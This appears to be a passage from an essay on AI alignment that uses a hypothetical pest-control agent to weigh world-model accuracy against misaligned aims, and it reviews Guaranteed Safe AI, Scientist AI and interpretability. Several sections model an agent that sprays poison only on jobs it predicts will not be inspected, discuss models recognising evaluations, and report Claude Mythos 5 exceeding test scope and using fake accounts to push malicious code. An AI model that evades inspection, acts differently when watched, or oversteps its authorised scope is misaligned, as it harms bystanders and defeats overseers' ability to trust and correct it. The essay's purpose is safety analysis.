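| Side-effect penalty | No | Only if the penalty is strong | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough | Useful changes also become less attractive |
| Human feedback | Yes, after someone reports harm | Yes, after someone reports harm | Yes, if the slack allows traps | People's time, and usually at least one accident |
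| Expectation Alignment | No | Not designed for this | Yes | Questions, and a model of the user's beliefs |
| Instruction to quit when unsure | No | Yes, if it obeys | Perhaps, if it obeys | Abandoned work |
| Described tools with automatic blocking | Yes, if the author knew of the danger or blocks unknown cases | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | Writing the descriptions, and blocked legitimate actions |

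A verifier that ran on the same model as the agent caught many risky actions in earlier experiments, but such a verifier also can't help an agent that has never considered the duct.

For that agent, the knowledge or the suspicion has to come from someone else, and the best source depends on how bad the first accident would be. Feedback is good enough for a robot that scratches walls, since someone can repaint them after the first complaint. If the first spraying could kill someone, the operator needs a rule that applies before any accident, though the rule need not name the danger. For example, if the operator knows from experience that one storeroom in 20 hides something as harmful as the duct, they can require the agent to ask the caretaker before every spraying. The answer will make a difference only one time in 20, but each time it does, it raises the score by 16 points, from −11 to 5.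 The rule is therefore worth having as long as asking lowers the score by less than 16/20 = 0.8 points each time.

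## What an accurate world model does and does not secure

An operator who asks the caretaker before every spraying supplies information that the storeroom agent's world model lacks. The main objection to treating misalignment as a defect of knowledge is that such information improves only the agent's predictions, which the planner uses to serve whatever aims the agent has. This objection rests on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

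### Four agents

Suppose the operator sometimes inspects the agent's work and replaces any agent caught spraying near people. An agent with good aims gives the sleeper full weight, while an agent with bad aims gives her none but does not want the operator to replace it.

| | Good aims | Bad aims |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | Knows about the duct and sets traps. | Knows about the duct and knows that nobody is inspecting today. It sprays. |
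| Faulty model | Does not know about the duct. It sprays and poisons the sleeper by mistake. | Wrongly believes that the operator inspects every job. It sets traps. |

When their faulty models are corrected, the agent with good aims learns about the duct and switches from spray to traps, while the agent with bad aims learns that inspections are rare and switches from traps to spray. Better knowledge therefore protects the sleeper only if the agent already cares about her. A moral realist could say that the agents with bad aims also lack the knowledge that her suffering matters, but an agent could know this and still not act on it.

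### When better knowledge makes an agent more dangerous

Suppose the operator inspects 30% of jobs, and the agent loses 20 points if it is caught spraying. As before, spray is worth 9 to an agent that ignores the sleeper, and traps are worth 5. If the agent cannot tell which jobs the operator will inspect, it rates spray at 9 − (0.3 × 20) = 3 and always sets traps.

If it can tell which jobs are inspected, it sets traps on those and sprays on the rest, for an average of (0.3 × 5) + (0.7 × 9) = 7.8. It then poisons the sleeper on 0.7 × 20% = 14% of jobs, while the inspectors see a perfect record. Guessing right more than 63% of the time on both kinds of job is enough for it to gain by spraying whenever it guesses that a job won't be inspected.

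A better model of people has a similar effect, because it helps the agent predict which explanations an inspector would believe. This adds to the danger Marklund and colleagues described, in which a more competent planner finds more damaging ways to pursue a flawed objective.

A common argument goes further and holds that, because power helps with almost any goal, agents with many different bad aims would seek it, possibly until humans had none left. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conclusion is much stronger than the premise. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI agent could find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity to get it. The catastrophic conclusion requires showing that agents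 will care extremely little about what happens to people. Showing that they are misaligned is not enough, since an agent that gives slightly too much weight to green tea is also misaligned.

Thorstad doubts that capable systems will have such extreme aims, partly because language models understand morality well. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it gave sensible reasons. Such answers are weak evidence, since agents in other experiments recognised a danger when asked but went ahead anyway. Thorstad's main point about the degree of misalignment still holds, however. The storeroom agent that avoids inspections does not seek power over humanity and endangers only the people near its storerooms.

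### Models that recognise tests

Current models represent their own situation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. It reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This shows that the model's picture of its situation includes the possibility of a test. It does not show that the model can tell tests from ordinary work, which also depends on how often it suspects a test when there is none. Suppose the storeroom agent suspects an inspection on 96% of inspected jobs and 5% of uninspected jobs. It can then spray on the 95% of uninspected jobs where it does not suspect an inspection, with little risk of being caught. If it suspects an inspection on 96% of both kinds of job,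 its suspicion does not help it tell them apart, and it always sets traps.

The 96% figure is even weaker evidence about the model's aims, because a model that would behave just as well unobserved could notice the same signs of a test. Evidence about aims requires comparing what a model does when it suspects a test with what it does when it doesn't. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this difference.

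Anthropic looked for a connection between awareness of tests and behavior. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript. In 43% of transcripts, the score meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. Awareness of tests therefore seems to affect what these models do, but the percentages don't show whether it makes their behavior better or worse. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because it thinks no real person can get hurt.

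A case of risk-taking came to light in the summer of 2026. AISI had asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left real internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

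Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. As in the original incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. If this belief fully explained the attacks, Mythos 5 would have had a causal gap, a false belief about its present situation, and a more accurate world model would have protected the developer. But Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. That looks more like a moral gap, or knowledge it had but did not use when it acted.

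Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the victims as simulated. A model with bad aims and a model with a convenient false belief could produce the same reasoning.

XenoSpectrum reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The cause could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated. More tests of the same kind cannot settle this, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. Watching models during real use would help, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

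### Guaranteed Safe AI

If people cannot reliably establish an agent's aims, they could instead check its plans against a world model they control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of violating it.

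The main attraction is that verification does not depend on the agent being trustworthy. An agent that ignores the sleeper can propose spraying, but the verifier will reject the plan if the specification protects her and the world model contains the duct.

The definition allows a single world model, a set of models or a probability distribution over models, and the choice matters. Suppose the specification limits the risk of harming anyone in the building to 1%. The duct exists, so spraying really has a 20% chance of harming the sleeper.

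| What the verifier checks against | Calculated risk of spraying | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One model, without a duct | 0% | Approve |
| Two models, with and without a duct, judged by the worse result | 20% | Reject |
| A distribution that gives the duct a 10% chance | 2% | Reject |
| A distribution that gives the duct a 4% chance | 0.8% | Approve |

Every calculation in the table is correct, but two of them allow the agent to poison the sleeper. By definition, the guarantee holds only "with respect to the world model". Suppose a proof limits the risk to ε if the model covers everything relevant, and the probability that the model omits something relevant is δ. The overall risk is then at most ε + δ. If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, the limit is just over 5%. Reducing δ requires a better model, because a stricter proof reduces only ε.

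Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, not the whole world. Where feasible, it should overestimate those effects rather than underestimate them. A cautious engineer could model every wall as if air might pass through it. The verifier would then reject spraying even if nobody had found the duct. It would also reject spraying in storerooms with solid walls, at a loss of 4 points each time.

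Because the model has to cover only what is relevant to the specification, a specification that omits something morally important also allows the model to omit the causes that affect it. If the specification protects only the goods in the storeroom, for example, the model can leave out the duct and still meet the definition.

An agent with bad aims could also know more than the verifier. If the agent has found the duct but the verifier's model lacks it, the agent can spray after the verifier has certified the action as safe. Even an agent without bad aims could exploit errors in the verifier's model, as agents already exploit errors in learned simulators.

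### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Ordinary language models are a doubtful source of a trustworthy world model. They learn to imitate people, who have their own aims and sometimes lie, and developers then train the models to please evaluators. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitating human drives could explain why some current systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a different kind of system, called Scientist AI. Its central component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. The Predictor can predict what a liar will say or what a plan will cause, but its designers give it no preference about what happens. Any goal-seeking happens in separate code, called the scaffold, which people can inspect.

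The training data distinguish facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something someone said, such as the Flat Earth Society FAQ's 2025 statement that the Earth accelerates upward. To explain why someone made a claim, the Predictor has to consider whether it is true, as well as other possible reasons for making it. This should teach the Predictor to estimate what is true instead of repeating what people say.

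The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability each statement would have after updating a broad prior on all the data. Training rewards closeness to this target and never rewards the effects of releasing a prediction. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor based on how well things went after deployment. They can add later observations to the data for a future Predictor, but not use them to steer the current one. Bengio and colleagues call such training consequence-invariant.

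As a guardrail, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing a candidate answer, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of a harmful event. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the storeroom's operator will spray if the system answers a question about doses. The sleeper has a 1% chance of falling ill anyway. If the Predictor's world model includes the duct, it estimates a 21% chance of illness after an answer. The log-odds rise by 3.3, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 withholds the answer. It would still do so if the Predictor assigned only a 4% probability to the duct's existence. The guardrail is strict because it compares odds, so even doubling a one-in-a-million risk would trigger it by raising the log-odds by 0.7.

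### What the safety theorem proves

The worry is that training could produce a Predictor that does steer events, by underestimating the harm from certain answers so that they get past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a limit that people set. They prove that, at every step of training,

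P(Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The possible Predictors at the start of training can be sorted into groups with similar training loss, or overall error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is a limit on how many times more common training can make them within a group. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

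The proof takes a few lines, because it assumes that such a C exists and then averages over the groups. The substantive argument is that C and R are both small. C should be small because training contains no signal that favours dangerous Predictors. R should be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

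Bengio and colleagues present this number as an illustration. The theorem holds without independence, but R could then be far larger. One false generalisation, such as "flattery never harms anyone", could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of Predictors with similar loss shared it, R would be at least 1%. Nobody can calculate R or C directly in practice, but researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

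The framework also assumes that at least one of the causal models the Predictor could consider is correct. This is a much safer assumption than in the storeroom cases with a misspecified model, because the candidates include programs and descriptions of any length. However, including models with a duct does not help much if the data contain no evidence of one, since an honest Predictor would then give the duct little more than its prior probability.

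### Objections to Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues argue that training gives a Predictor no reason to make the world more predictable to reduce its errors, because the data are fixed before training starts and nothing that happens after deployment feeds back into the current Predictor. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-running schemes harder.

Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts a shortage of insect spray, people may rush to buy it and cause the shortage. The proposal therefore treats releasing a forecast as an intervention, and the Predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold announced a given number. Sometimes more than one forecast would come true if announced, and the scaffold has to choose between them. Its choice still influences events, but people can see it, and it follows explicit rules they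 have reviewed, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

A harder objection is that a system's answers may not reflect everything it represents internally. The Predictor has to reason through statements in ordinary language that improve its predictions during training, so invented explanations should make its predictions less accurate. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, since the network could contain beliefs that no sentence expresses. They argue that the theorem still applies because a hidden schemer would need the same rare pattern of coordinated errors, but this argument is only as strong as the case for a small R.

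Moral claims are a separate problem because the system can record that someone said "torture is wrong" without settling whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues offer no guarantee that it would find the moral truth, so people have to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues write that producing a definition that withstands optimisation pressure would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They think an imperfect definition is good enough here because only the guardrail uses it. But if the guardrail screens a capable agent's proposals, the agent's search for plans that pass puts the definition under this same pressure.

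The theorem covers only harm that comes from misaligned goals in the Predictor itself. It does not cover honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest Predictor, or agents that engineers build on top of one. The storeroom agent's original error was a single honest mistake about a duct, so it falls outside the theorem. The theorem also measures danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, not by the true state of the world, and leaves open whether the data are enough for the posterior to recognise the relevant hazards. The paper does not supply an algorithm for separating facts from claims, and it reports no experiments.

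### Reading values out of a world model

Another proposal is to develop tools for reading and editing a world model that an AI system has already learned. Developers currently reward what they can measure, such as the number of dead insects or whether anyone complains. If they could read the model, they could find where it represents the sleeper's health and train a new agent to protect that, even if she never complains.

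Supporters think this is feasible because some concepts are so useful for describing the world that different learners will converge on them, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An AI system that predicts events in buildings well would then represent people, rooms and illness in much the way we do. Supporters also expect a capable planner to keep its knowledge in a consistent format, because any fact might matter for any plan. If so, researchers could learn to read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. The planner's goals and habits might not be in a consistent format.

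Experiments with language models give some reason for doubt. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, its descriptions of the tower put it in Rome, but its descriptions of Rome did not mention the tower. This suggests that the model did not store its facts about Rome in one place. Supporters reply that more capable systems will have to organise their knowledge better.

Critics also point out that a model may contain several overlapping versions of a concept. One version of "health" might cover only illnesses that somebody reports, and a developer who picked that version would train an agent to ignore unreported ones. The versions a model contains depend on how it learned, so developers may have to shape its training as well as inspect the result. A plausible but wrong choice could be worse than an obvious failure, because people would trust the agent.

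Some critics add that two agents can share every concept and still want different things. Supporters agree that understanding what a paperclip is does not make a system want to produce paperclips. They propose using the shared concept as a target when training an agent. This answers the conceptual objection, but it leaves open whether the trained agent would pursue that target or only something that resembles it in the situations the developers tried.

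### Which gap each proposal addresses

For a causal gap like the missing duct, each proposal depends on a different source of knowledge. Guaranteed Safe AI depends on the model's builders, who must either know about the duct or make the model conservative about walls. Scientist AI depends on data. Its guardrail can act on a small probability of harm, so records of a few ducts in similar buildings might be enough to make it withhold the answer about doses. A readable world model depends on its readers. Someone who knows the building could notice that the duct is missing, as doctors could notice the asthma rule in a readable model of pneumonia patients, but they must still know what to look for.

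When the gap is moral, the first two proposals block the agent's harmful plans from outside without changing its aims. They protect the sleeper if the specification or the definition of the harmful event includes her. Only the third proposal tries to make the agent itself give her moral weight, and it needs the most progress in interpretability and training before anyone could rely on it.

None of the proposals stops an operator who wants to harm the sleeper. The operator could remove the guardrail and ask an honest Predictor which rooms the spray would reach. *AI Safety* therefore treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system that also includes independent verification and operational controls.

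An operator who means well but has never thought about the neighbours is easier to help. A specification that protects "everyone in the building" covers the sleeper even if nobody thought of her. It also gives the verifier more to check, because the world model must now include every route by which the spray could reach anyone in the building.
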